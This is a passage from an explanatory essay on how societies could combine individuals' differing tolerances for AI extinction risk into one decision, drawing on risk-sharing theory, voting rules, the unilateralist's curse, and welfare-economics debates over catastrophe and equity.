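The speakers' disagreements about existential risk were mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes people cannot permanently control superintelligent AI, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Their disagreements included how fast AI's capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection.

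This suggests that better evidence could resolve much of the dispute over extinction, at least among experts. But two people who call extinction unacceptable may still accept very different probabilities of it, for example 1% and 0.001%. Koçak and colleagues' method can easily miss such differences, because speakers left value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise, and the language models had to infer 42.5% of them. The guests of one technology podcast are also a poor guide to the general public's risk tolerance.

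Surveys need to ask separately how large people think a risk is and how much of it they would accept. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent if these experts think the risk is smaller than others claim but still too large to ignore.

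## Turning many individual limits into one decision

Even if surveys could measure everyone's limit perfectly, society would still need a way to turn those limits into one decision. In the 1960s, economists solved a version of this problem for financial risks by dividing the risk into pieces that suit each person. Nobody can divide extinction this way, so any rule for setting one limit will leave some people dissatisfied.

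### Sharing a financial risk

In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson asked when a group that must take a risk together can act as if it were one person. His answer uses risk tolerance, measured in money. According to Smith's *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2004), someone with a risk tolerance of $100,000 is roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning $100,000 or losing $50,000. Wilson showed that if the members of a group agree on the probabilities and divide the risk efficiently, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances.

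This works because the cost of bearing a risk grows faster than the risk itself. A person with tolerance t who takes a share s of a small gamble values that share at about

s × m − s² × σ² / (2t)

Here m is the gamble's average payoff and σ² is its variance, which measures how spread out the payoffs are. Doubling a person's share doubles the average payoff but quadruples the penalty for risk.

Suppose Ana has a risk tolerance of 1 and Ben has a risk tolerance of 3, in units of $100,000. If Ana takes a share s of a gamble and Ben takes the rest, the total cost of the risk is proportional to s²/1 + (1 − s)²/3. This total is smallest when Ana takes a quarter and Ben takes three quarters. It is then 1/4, the same as for one person with a tolerance of 4. An even split gives 1/3, which is no better than if Ben took the whole gamble.

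Suppose the gamble is an even chance of winning $60,000 or losing $40,000, and neither person's tolerance changes with wealth. Ana would pay about $2,000 to avoid the whole gamble, while Ben would value it at about $5,900. If they divide it efficiently, Ana's quarter is worth $1,700 to her and Ben's three quarters are worth $5,200 to him, for a total of $6,900. Ana benefits from sharing a gamble she would have refused on her own.

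Ana and Ben will also agree about which other small gambles to take. Smith divides a person's tolerance by their share to find how tolerant that person wants the group to be. This is 1 ÷ 1/4 for Ana and 3 ÷ 3/4 for Ben, so both want a group tolerance of 4. If each had to hold half, Ana would want 2 and Ben would want 6, and they would often disagree.

Smith's example has three shareholders with risk tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million. When each owns a third of the company, they value an even chance of $5 million or nothing at between $1.994 million and $2.202 million. After they trade shares in the gamble, their valuations lie between $2.146 million and $2.148 million, which reduces the gap between the highest and lowest from $208,000 to $2,000.

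Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986), in *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, later derived the same sum as an approximation for people with identical beliefs. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's result for groups whose members disagree about the probabilities. Such a group can act as one person if each member's payoff is a linear function of the group's payoff, but this condition is not always necessary, as Wilson had thought it was.

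A group can become less tolerant of risk when one of its members becomes more tolerant, according to *Collective risk aversion* (2013). This can happen because the efficient division of risk then gives that member more of the losses, and they may have little left to risk after a bad outcome.

### Why people can't share extinction in the same way

Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a syndicate as a group that chooses among monetary risks, agrees on how to divide the payoff, and departs from the status quo only if every member consents. Several of these conditions fail when the risk is extinction.

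Ana is willing to take part in the money gamble because Ben covers $30,000 of the $40,000 loss. They can't split the loss from extinction this way, because both would lose their lives and nobody would be left to cover anything. People could still divide the gains from a successful AI, and whether this could persuade the most reluctant to accept the risk is a question about compensation.

A larger population doesn't raise society's tolerance for extinction risk. Smith considers an investor with a risk tolerance of $100,000 who has put $10,000 into a $10 billion company. She owns a millionth of it, so she would like the company to behave as if it had a risk tolerance of $100 billion. Large companies can take large financial risks because each shareholder bears so little of them. But everyone bears all of an extinction risk, whether the population is five or eight billion. An investor may sensibly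 want an AI company to take large risks with its money, but her reason for wanting this doesn't extend to risks to her life.

Without trade to bring them together, people's limits stay as far apart as they were. Smith analyzes this case, assuming only that a company should prefer one gamble to another if some shareholders prefer it and none prefer the alternative. The company's valuation of a gamble must then lie between the lowest and highest valuations its shareholders would want it to use, and his assumptions give no tighter bounds. By the same reasoning, if five people have break-even risks of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%, the group's limit could be anywhere from 0.1% to 40%.

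### Five people and one cap

These are the limits of the surgeon, the office worker, the cleaner, the programmer and the patient described earlier. Suppose the five must agree on a cap before anyone knows how dangerous the AI will be. The AI goes ahead if its risk turns out to be below the cap. Each person's ideal cap is their own limit, because a lower cap might block a gamble they want and a higher one might allow a gamble they would refuse.

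The table shows the cap each rule produces. The last column shows what would happen if the patient falsely claimed a limit of 90% and everyone else told the truth. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | Cap | People who want a lower cap | Cap if the patient claims 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.1% | None | 0.1% |
| Median voter | 2% | Surgeon and office worker | 2% |
| Average limit | 10.6% | Everyone but the patient | 20.6% |
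| Sum of utilities | 13.9% | Everyone but the patient | 64.6% |
| Anyone can act alone | 40% | Everyone but the patient | 40% |

Unanimity protects people from any risk they would reject. But it gives the most cautious person complete control, and the patient may die waiting for an AI that the surgeon won't allow. It also becomes stricter as the group grows. Among eight billion people, someone will expect to lose from even a perfectly safe AI, so a rule of strict unanimity would amount to a ban. A person with a veto may also pretend to be more cautious than they are, in the hope that others will pay for their consent. (Someone might defend the veto as a moral right regardless of these costs, which is a separate argument.)

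Under majority rule, the cap is 2%, because three of the five would vote to raise any lower cap and three would vote to lower any higher one. The rule is simple and gives everyone an equal say, but it ignores how much people care. If the actual risk were 3%, the surgeon, the office worker and the cleaner would block the AI, even though going ahead would leave them only slightly worse off and would help the patient enormously.

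A planner who adds up utilities takes these differences into account. Let U₀ be the value of a person's life without the AI, δ* the person's limit and r the actual risk. The break-even formula implies that going ahead changes the person's expected utility by

U₀ × (δ* − r) / (1 − δ*)

If U₀ is the same for all five, then at a risk of 3% the three opponents together lose about 6% of the value of one present life, while the programmer and the patient together gain 69%, so the planner would go ahead. At a risk of 12%, the surgeon loses 11.9%, the office worker 11.1%, the cleaner 10.2% and the programmer 2.2%. These losses add up to 35.4%, but the patient gains 46.7%, so the planner would still go ahead even though four of the five object. The planner would stop only if the risk exceeded 13.9%.

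This is higher than the average limit because people with high limits gain more utility from each percentage point drop in risk. Adding up utilities in effect takes a weighted average of the limits, with the patient's counting about 1.7 times as much as the surgeon's. The plain average has no such justification because it treats a limit as a measure of welfare, when a limit is only the risk at which a person's gains and losses balance.

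Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add up utilities, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. The 13.9% cap depends heavily on the assumption that all five people value their present lives equally. Suppose the patient expects to live 12 more years without the AI, the others expect 40, and the planner counts every year of life equally. The cap then falls to 7.4%, and the planner would reject the 12% risk. A planner who prioritized the worse off might instead give the patient extra weight and raise the cap again.

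Potential gains are also unlimited, whereas a person who gains nothing from the AI loses at most a fraction r of the value of their present life. At a risk of 12%, a patient whose limit really was 90% would outweigh 65 surgeons. People who think everyone should have some protection against being outweighed by other people's hoped-for gains will find this hard to accept.

### Exaggeration

Under majority rule, people usually have no reason to lie about their limits, because lying won't move the cap in their favour. If the patient claims 90% instead of 40%, the median stays at 2%. The surgeon can't lower the median by claiming a lower limit, because hers is already below it.

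The average is much easier to manipulate. If the patient claimed a limit of 100%, the other four could respond by claiming zero. The cap would then be 20%, nearly twice the average of their true limits, and none of the five could bring it closer to their own true limit by changing their claim.

The sum of utilities is the most vulnerable to false claims. The patient's false claim of 90% would raise the cap from 13.9% to 64.6%. The surgeon could retaliate by claiming that her present life is worth ten times as much as anyone else's. If hers were the only false claim, the cap would fall from 13.9% to 5.5%. Nobody could check either claim directly. Smith considers utilities difficult to compare in practice even among the shareholders of one company, and he works with bounds on the company's risk tolerance partly to avoid comparing them.

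A government therefore can't simply ask people how much they would gain and add up the answers. It could estimate those gains from people's ages, incomes and health, but the estimates would miss much of the difference between individuals. Majority rule needs far less information, which is a strong practical argument for it even though it ignores how strong people's preferences are.

### The unilateralist's curse

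When anyone can act alone, the person with the highest limit sets the level of risk for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is dangerous even if everybody wants the same thing. In the paper's model, each of several people can launch a project and wants to do so only if it would benefit the world. They don't know the project's true value, V, so each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error.

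Suppose the project is harmful, so V is negative. The probability that a particular person mistakenly considers it beneficial is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. With N people acting independently, the probability that at least one launches the project is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the project's true value, V, is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would launch the project by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that somebody launches it is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average estimate is accurate. But the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

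Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. They give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know its design, and each had kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

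With AI, the effect of differences in people's limits would add to the effect of errors in their risk estimates. A developer who accepts risks of up to 10% but underestimates them by a factor of four will go ahead when the true risk is 40%.

The same problem arises in reverse when anyone can block a project. If V is +1 and five people each have a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will wrongly use it, which is another argument against requiring unanimity. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, who stayed dead because the goddess of the underworld would release him only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. But a mistaken veto on AI can be lifted later, at least for those who live long enough to benefit, while a mistaken launch could be permanent.

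Sharing information would help, although people may still disagree afterwards, and some information is itself dangerous. Each person could also demand a higher estimate before acting, since their estimate will matter only if nobody else has acted. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A company with three competitors would therefore need to be much more confident than a monopolist that its AI was worth the risk. But it would also need to know how many others could act and how often they make mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do this calculation.

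A simpler solution is to hold a majority vote and respect the result. With five people and V at −1, the chance of launching a harmful project falls from 58% to 3%, because three people would have to make the same mistake. (This assumes independent errors. If all five rely on the same flawed research, voting will help much less.)

It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among those able to launch a project leaves out everyone else who would suffer the consequences. It also leaves out people who could have built the technology but decided it was too dangerous. If only the heads of AI companies voted on how much risk to take, researchers who stayed out of the industry for fear of a catastrophe would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues discuss these objections without settling them, but note that the people capable of acting are often easy to identify.

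Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own proposal. Many people now admired for advancing progress acted against the wishes of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post that defends unilateral action, uses this concession to support its case. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse partly offset their conformity.

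The historical record is even less reassuring for extinction risks. Nobody could have recorded a case in which a maverick wiped out humanity, so a long list of beneficial rebellions is weak evidence about how likely the next one is to cause extinction.

### Weitzman's voting rule

A majority vote treats a cap that is too high and a cap that is too low as equally bad. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, asks what to do when one of these errors is worse. His example is geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. He cites a cost of around $8 billion a year, low enough for one determined country to act alone. Countries want different amounts of cooling, but they all get the same amount. If any country can add particles and none can easily undo the effect, the world gets the amount wanted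 by the country that wants the most cooling. Weitzman calls this a free-driver problem, in contrast to the free-rider problem, in which countries leave others to pay for cutting emissions.

In his model, each citizen has a preferred level of geoengineering. The citizen's loss is λ for every unit above that level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. If λ is 3/4, a unit too much is three times as bad as a unit too little.

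Suppose a planner considers raising the level slightly. Let F be the share of people who already have at least as much as they want. Raising the level costs each of them λ, and it benefits each of the others by 1 − λ. The total benefit is larger than the total cost if

(1 − λ) × (1 − F) > λ × F

This simplifies to 1 − F > λ, so the planner should raise the level as long as the share of people who want more is greater than λ. Voting gives the same result if an increase requires a share λ of the votes and a decrease requires only 1 − λ. When λ is 1/2, this is ordinary majority rule. Weitzman suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily" as he admits, that increases in geoengineering should need three quarters of the votes.

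With a three-quarters rule, our five people would choose a cap of 1%. Four of them would vote to raise it from 0.1% to 1%, but only three would vote to raise it to 2%. If λ were above 4/5, the surgeon's limit of 0.1% would apply. In a large population, a λ of 0.99 gives a cap that only 1% of people consider too high. In the Australian survey, half of the respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe, so any supermajority rule would set the cap below 1%, at least for the benefits those respondents had in mind.

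Under Weitzman's rule, as under majority voting, voters can't gain by exaggerating. Groups of voters can't gain by coordinating their lies, either. The rule also avoids an argument about who should pay whom, so he thinks it could be easier to agree on than a deal to cut emissions.

But the rule is optimal only if everyone has the same λ and losses rise linearly on both sides of the preferred level. Weitzman says he can't give a strong foundation for these assumptions, and they are hard to defend in the break-even model. There, a person loses as much utility when the actual risk is one point above their limit as they gain when it is one point below, and these amounts are larger for the patient than for the surgeon. To justify a supermajority, we need another reason to treat excessive risk as the worse error. One possible reason is that society can approve an AI next year if it was too cautious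 this year, but it can't reverse an extinction. Another is that imposing a danger on someone may be worse than withholding a benefit.

A voting rule also has no effect on a country or company that ignores it. Weitzman proposes an international assembly with the power to penalise those who disobey, but concedes he has no good answer to why countries would join. The most enthusiastic AI developer would have the most to lose by joining, since it would otherwise get its way.

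### When a few people decide

Nobody has asked the public to vote on a cap. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They warn that these leaders' preferences would replace everyone else's, which they call "dictatorial" aggregation. Humanity could then behave as if it were far less risk-averse than the average or median person, or even as if it enjoyed risk.

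Their main calculations assume a risk aversion (γ) above 1, in line with most estimates for individuals. They suggest that a γ of 1 or less could partly represent a world in which unusually bold leaders decide. If the value of a life-year stays at 6, as in the earlier table, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 more than triples the acceptable risk, and everyone would face the extra risk.

Growiec and Prettner infer the leaders' boldness from their public appearances and careers. This is weak evidence because competition can push cautious leaders to gamble too. For the same reason, replacing the leaders wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk.

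Letting a few people decide isn't always too risky. If the surgeon had sole control of the AI, the limit would be 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would avoid the unilateralist's curse, because height is unrelated to optimism about the project. The danger is greater when several people can act independently, or when people gain control because they are optimistic.

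Suppose one person in five has a limit of 40%, as in our example, and the rest have limits of 10% or less. A single developer chosen at random would have a 20% chance of being willing to run a 40% risk. With three independent developers, the chance that at least one is willing rises to 49%, and with ten it rises to 89%. If enthusiasts are more likely than other people to start AI companies, these chances are higher.

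## Social welfare functions for a risk that strikes everyone together

A planner who adds up utilities ignores the fact that extinction would kill everyone together, which is one of its most distinctive features. Ten deaths count ten times as much as one in the sum, whether they happen in separate accidents or the same one. Many economists think a planner should care how harms are distributed, but they disagree about whether dying together makes a risk worse or better. The disagreement starts with the theorem that gives planners a reason to add up utilities.

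### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum of utilities from three premises:

1. Each person ranks risky prospects by their expected utility.
2. The planner also ranks prospects by expected utility, using some measure of how good each outcome is for society.
3. The planner respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner, and if everyone prefers one of them, so does the planner.

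If all three hold and everyone uses the same probabilities, the planner's measure must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

By the third premise, two prospects that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good for society, so the planner's value for a prospect can depend only on those expected utilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between two prospects. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between its values under the two prospects, and by the second premise the planner's value must be halfway too. The same holds for a biased coin, with averages weighted by its odds. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities meets this condition for every pair of prospects.

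A planner who accepts the premises and weights everyone equally must therefore consider utilities of 6 and 0 just as good as 3 and 3. Equal weights require a further premise of impartiality and a way to compare one person's utility with another's. The utilities represent how people choose between risks, so someone who doubts that they measure well-being can accept the theorem without concluding that society should maximise total well-being. The premises have other problems when people differ in their beliefs or attitudes to risk.

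For a one-off extinction risk, the theorem leads to the same formula that Jones uses, with weighted totals in place of one person's welfare:

δ* = 1 − Σ aᵢU₀ᵢ / Σ aᵢU₁ᵢ

Here U₀ᵢ is person i's welfare without the AI, and U₁ᵢ is their welfare if it succeeds.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's planner doesn't care about giving people a fair chance. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) presents the objection with two people, Ann and Bob, and a prize worth 4 units of utility to whoever gets it. The planner can give the prize to Ann or toss a coin for it. Either way, one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0, so the sum is the same. Diamond thinks the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a chance.

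Diamond objects to the second premise. A planner who maximises expected utility and is indifferent between Ann winning and Bob winning must also be indifferent between choosing either one outright and tossing a coin to decide.

One response is to drop the second premise and apply the planner's concern for equality to people's expected utilities. Tossing the coin gives Ann and Bob 2 each, which is more equal than 4 and 0. From the 1980s onwards, critics objected that such a planner could never hand over the prize. Once the coin lands in Ann's favour, her expected utility is 4 and Bob's is 0 again, so the planner should toss another coin. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who defended this approach in 1992, answered that the planner can take into account that Bob has already had his chance.

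The philosopher John Broome instead keeps Harsanyi's theorem and changes the utilities. If being treated fairly matters to Ann and Bob, losing a fair coin toss is better for either of them than never having had a chance. If the loser gets a utility of 0.5 instead of 0, the coin toss has a total of 4.5, compared with 4 for simply giving Ann the prize. This reply works, but it makes the theorem less informative, since we could defend almost any policy by adding enough considerations to people's utilities.

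Diamond's objection has little force against extinction risk as such, because an AI that might kill everyone already gives everyone the same chance of dying from it. The objection applies more naturally to the gains from AI, since some people may have no real chance of receiving any.

### One coin and two lives

Suppose living is worth 1 to Ann and to Bob, and dying is worth 0. The table shows two ways a coin toss could determine who lives.

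| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both live | Both die |
| B | Ann lives and Bob dies | Bob lives and Ann dies |

The expected sum of utilities is 1 in both A and B. An ex ante planner, who looks at each person's prospects before the toss, can't distinguish them either, because Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of survival in both. An ex post planner, who looks at the outcomes, can distinguish them, because A always ends in equality, with both people alive or both dead, while B always leaves one alive and the other dead.

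Fleurbaey proposes an ex post rule that takes this difference into account. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of utility that would be equally good for society if everyone had it. Economists call this the equally distributed equivalent. The planner then takes its expected value. One version of the formula is

e = φ⁻¹( (1/n) × Σ φ(uᵢ) )

where φ is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. With square roots, the planner averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result.

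In A, the equivalent is 1 if both live and 0 if both die, so the expected value is 0.5. In B, it is always (1/2)², or 0.25. If Ann and Bob each toss their own coin, the expected value is 0.375. Fleurbaey's rule therefore ranks the shared risk first, independent risks second and one certain death last, even though the expected number of deaths is one in all three.

The same ranking holds for large populations. Jones compared the certain death of 10% of the population with a 10% chance of extinction. If we give the living a utility of 1 and use square roots again, the certain deaths score 0.9², or 0.81, and the extinction risk scores 0.9. A planner using this rule would accept an extinction risk of up to 19% to avoid the certain death of 10% of humanity. Jones acknowledges that many people would instinctively rank the two the other way.

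### Why Fleurbaey rejects the simpler rules

Fleurbaey's main complaint about ex ante egalitarianism is that it can approve a change that is certain to make things worse. He imagines a form of climate change that will either help the far north and south and hurt the tropics, or do the opposite. Suppose both regions now have a utility of 2, and the change is equally likely to give either one 4.2 and the other 0. Each region's expected utility rises to 2.1, so an ex ante egalitarian welcomes the change. But the planner already knows that one region will end up with 4.2 and the other with 0, which anyone with a strong enough dislike of inequality considers worse than 2 for each.

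This is also why Fleurbaey does not think unanimity is always binding. Both regions favour the change only because neither knows which of them will lose, and the loser would object if it knew. Unanimity is more convincing when everyone shares the same fate, because learning the outcome in advance wouldn't make people disagree.

The standard ex post alternative is to add up the square roots (or some similar function) of people's final utilities and take the expected value. This rule is prioritarian, meaning that a benefit counts for more when its recipient is worse off. Fleurbaey objects that it overrides people's wishes even when no inequality can arise. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of leaving everyone with a utility of 9 or everyone with a utility of 1, and the alternative gives everyone 4.5 for certain. Everyone prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is 5. But the rule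 ranks the certain outcome higher, because the average square root is about 2.12 for the certain outcome and 2 for the gamble.

The table below shows what this means for AI. It uses two people with average American consumption and a risk aversion (γ) of 2, so each now has a utility of 6. The figures are illustrative and don't come from Fleurbaey's paper.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk if both people's consumption doubles | If one person's rises tenfold and the other's falls by a third |
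|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| Ex ante egalitarian, with square roots | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| Fleurbaey's rule, with square roots | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| Standard ex post rule, with square roots | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Utility of the worst-off person only | 7.7% | No risk is acceptable |

If both people gain equally, only the standard ex post rule lowers the limit, because it treats them as more averse to risk than they are. A prioritarian could defend this by saying that extinction leaves everyone as badly off as possible, and that avoiding such an outcome deserves extra weight. But this means rejecting a gamble on behalf of people who all want to take it.

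Concern for equality lowers the limit on acceptable risk if the gains from AI are unequal, because it makes success less valuable. Extinction itself leaves no inequality among the people alive today. A planner who cares about equality may therefore refuse an AI that enriches one person at another's expense, but needs some other reason to consider everyone's death worse than the same number of separate deaths.

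### The utilities of the dead

Under Fleurbaey's rule, people unaffected by a risk can change whether it is acceptable, an awkward consequence he discusses at length. Suppose Bob has a certain utility of 2, and Ann can choose between a sure 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0. Ann is indifferent, and her choice doesn't affect Bob. Yet with square roots, the equivalent falls from 2 to about 1.7 if she gambles, because she will end up either above or below him. Bob could be someone who died long ago, so the acceptable risk from AI could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

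In an illustrative case where AI doubles everyone's consumption, adding 100 billion past people with a utility of 3 each to a living population of 8 billion lowers the limit from 7.7% to 4.1%. The planner could leave out past people, but then the evaluation would change as people died, which Fleurbaey considers a serious failure of rationality.

Fleurbaey also proves that a planner who meets two conditions must rank prospects by a weighted sum of utilities, with no concern for equality. The planner must accept any risk that a group of equally well-off people wants to share, provided that everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected, and must never prefer a prospect that is certain to turn out worse. These premises are much weaker than Harsanyi's. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that the only other possibility within Fleurbaey's class of rules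 is a special multiplicative formula, which can express concern for equality only if people's utilities stay within certain bounds.

Fleurbaey replies that it may be reasonable to compare ourselves with our ancestors. His rule discourages gambles that could leave later generations worse off than earlier ones, which resembles sustainability. This reason for caution is plausible for climate change, but it seems strange for extinction, because most people who fear extinction aren't worried about how we would compare with earlier generations.

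### Equal risks and large accidents

Concern for equality can also apply to the risks themselves. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a planner who cares only about the number of deaths can't both prefer equal risks and be averse to many deaths at once.

The case of two people shows why. Let p and q be their independent risks of death, and let w₀, w₁ and w₂ be the social value of zero, one and two deaths. The expected value is

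w₀ + (p + q)(w₁ − w₀) + pq(w₀ − 2w₁ + w₂)

If the total risk p + q is fixed, making the two risks more equal changes only the product pq, which is largest when they are equal. The planner therefore prefers equal risks only if w₀ + w₂ is greater than 2w₁. Such a planner would also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death, whereas a planner averse to catastrophes would prefer the one certain death.

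With N people, the choice is between one certain death and a 1/N risk for each person. If N is large and the risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that more than one person does. Spreading the risk equally gives everyone the same prospects but makes several deaths possible.

The conflict disappears if the planner cares about equal treatment separately from the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, a later paper by Keeney and Robert Winkler (1985), distinguishes the fairness of people's risks from the fairness of the eventual deaths, and includes both in its measure of social value alongside the loss of life. But no single rule can satisfy every idea of fairness. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) examines six conditions for fairness between two people exposed to a deadly hazard and works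 out which are compatible.

Keeney's result concerns how to divide a given amount of risk between people. An AI that could kill everyone already exposes them all equally, so the result doesn't show that a fair-minded planner should welcome extinction risk. But it does mean that an appeal to equal risks can't by itself justify special caution about extinction.

### Are people averse to catastrophes?

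People sometimes prefer to share a fate and sometimes don't. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, note that the US president and vice president fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. If each flight had a 1% risk of crashing, flying together would put the risk of losing both at 1%. Flying separately would reduce that risk to 0.01% but nearly double the risk of losing at least one.

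The economist Thomas Schelling advised a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective, to fly together. Each person has a 25% chance of dying either way. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they take the same plane, there is a 75% chance that nobody dies, and nobody will be left to grieve if it crashes.

Both choices make sense for reasons other than the number of deaths. A country needs someone to govern it, and members of a family don't want to live without each other. Extinction is more like the president's problem if humanity's survival matters, and more like the family's if the main concern is the suffering of survivors.

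Rheinberger and Treich define a catastrophe-averse person as someone who prefers a less spread-out distribution of deaths with the same average. They review 19 sets of results from studies that asked people to make hypothetical choices about other people's lives. In 13, people were catastrophe-accepting, meaning they preferred the more spread-out distribution. Three were mixed, and only three found catastrophe aversion. One of these was *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), by Max Hammerton and colleagues, which tested the choice between one certain death and independent risks and found that a majority displayed catastrophe aversion.

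People's attitude to risk can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A survey about extinction could easily make people appear either risk-averse or risk-seeking, depending on its wording.

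These studies are also weak evidence about attitudes to extinction because most of them involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk. Even the largest, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, involved up to 200 million deaths, which would leave most of humanity alive. Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people with the certain loss of 200. He argued that governments should give priority to preventing the larger loss, partly because losing about two-thirds of the US population would do more than a million times as much social damage as losing 200 people. Most participants had no reason to consider such effects. They could accept a gamble with a few hundred lives and still think that ending humanity would be far worse than the deaths alone.

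### The value of humanity continuing

Fleurbaey suspects that aversion to catastrophes seems attractive mainly because we worry about the generations that would follow. He says his framework can include those generations as additional individuals. But its population is fixed, whereas extinction determines whether later people exist. A planner therefore has to decide, without guidance from Fleurbaey's rule, whether preventing good lives counts as a loss.

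Growiec and Prettner propose a general social welfare function that lets the planner choose how much population size and inequality should matter. With S(t) for the probability that humanity is still alive at time t, it is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × S(t) × N(t)^ν × u( [Σ cᵢ(t)^μ]^(1/μ) ) dt

N is the number of people, cᵢ is person i's consumption, and ρ is the discount rate. The parameter ν sets the separate weight given to population size, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight. The parameter μ is 1 if only total consumption matters and falls without limit as aversion to inequality increases. The version named after Bentham has μ = 1 and ν = 1, and the one named after Mill has μ = 1 and ν = 0. The version named after Rawls is the limit as μ goes to minus infinity, with ν = 0.

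μ also affects how population size counts. If N people each consume c, the expression in square brackets, raised to the power 1/μ, equals N^(1/μ) × c. Doubling the population therefore doubles this value when μ is 1 but quadruples it when μ is 1/2. Using the average instead of the sum inside the brackets would remove this effect.

A stronger aversion to inequality changes the value of life among survivors, but it adds no special penalty for dying together, because S(t) multiplies the whole expression. Growiec and Prettner set inequality aside in their calculations. Counting population size matters more for extinction, because it makes the future more valuable when the population is growing. If the population grows at rate n, this has the same effect as reducing the discount rate from ρ to ρ − νn.

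Counting future people doesn't always make the planner more cautious, because they stand to lose their lives if the AI fails but benefit if it succeeds. As with patience, the effect on the acceptable risk depends on γ.

The limit also depends on how well later generations would do without the AI. Suppose success would raise the present generation's utility from 6 to 6.5, which gives a limit of 7.7%. Suppose also that ten later generations of the same size would each have a utility of 7 if humanity survived, with or without this AI, because they would become rich anyway. The total is then 76 without the AI and 76.5 with it, and the limit falls to 0.65%. If the AI would instead raise later generations' utility by the same proportion as the present generation's, the limit would still be 7.7%. Counting future people is therefore a strong argument for caution mainly if they would do well without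 us taking the gamble now.

Someone who believes that people who never exist lose nothing will reject this argument, but may still think the end of humanity is bad in itself. The introduction to *The Paradox of Doom*, also by Growiec and Prettner, mentions the loss of human history and heritage as a reason extinction might be worse than the loss of all individual lives. It also raises the possibility that the past matters only because of what it offers people alive today.

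Under a simple sum of utilities, a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population if the end of humanity counts as any loss beyond the deaths of everyone alive. Under Fleurbaey's rule, that additional loss must be much larger for the same ranking to hold. With square roots, it would have to be at least nine-tenths as large as the loss from the deaths themselves.

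### Individual death and extinction

Even a planner who places no separate value on humanity's survival may treat extinction differently from ordinary death, because children can replace people who die. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner model this with two risks. In each period, humanity goes extinct with probability M, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m.

Selfish people treat the risk of extinction, M, and their individual risk of death, m, alike, because either event would end their lives. They discount each successive period by a factor of (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who cares equally about every member of their family line also counts births, at a rate b, so their factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If births exactly offset deaths, this becomes 1 − M, and they discount the future only for the risk of extinction.

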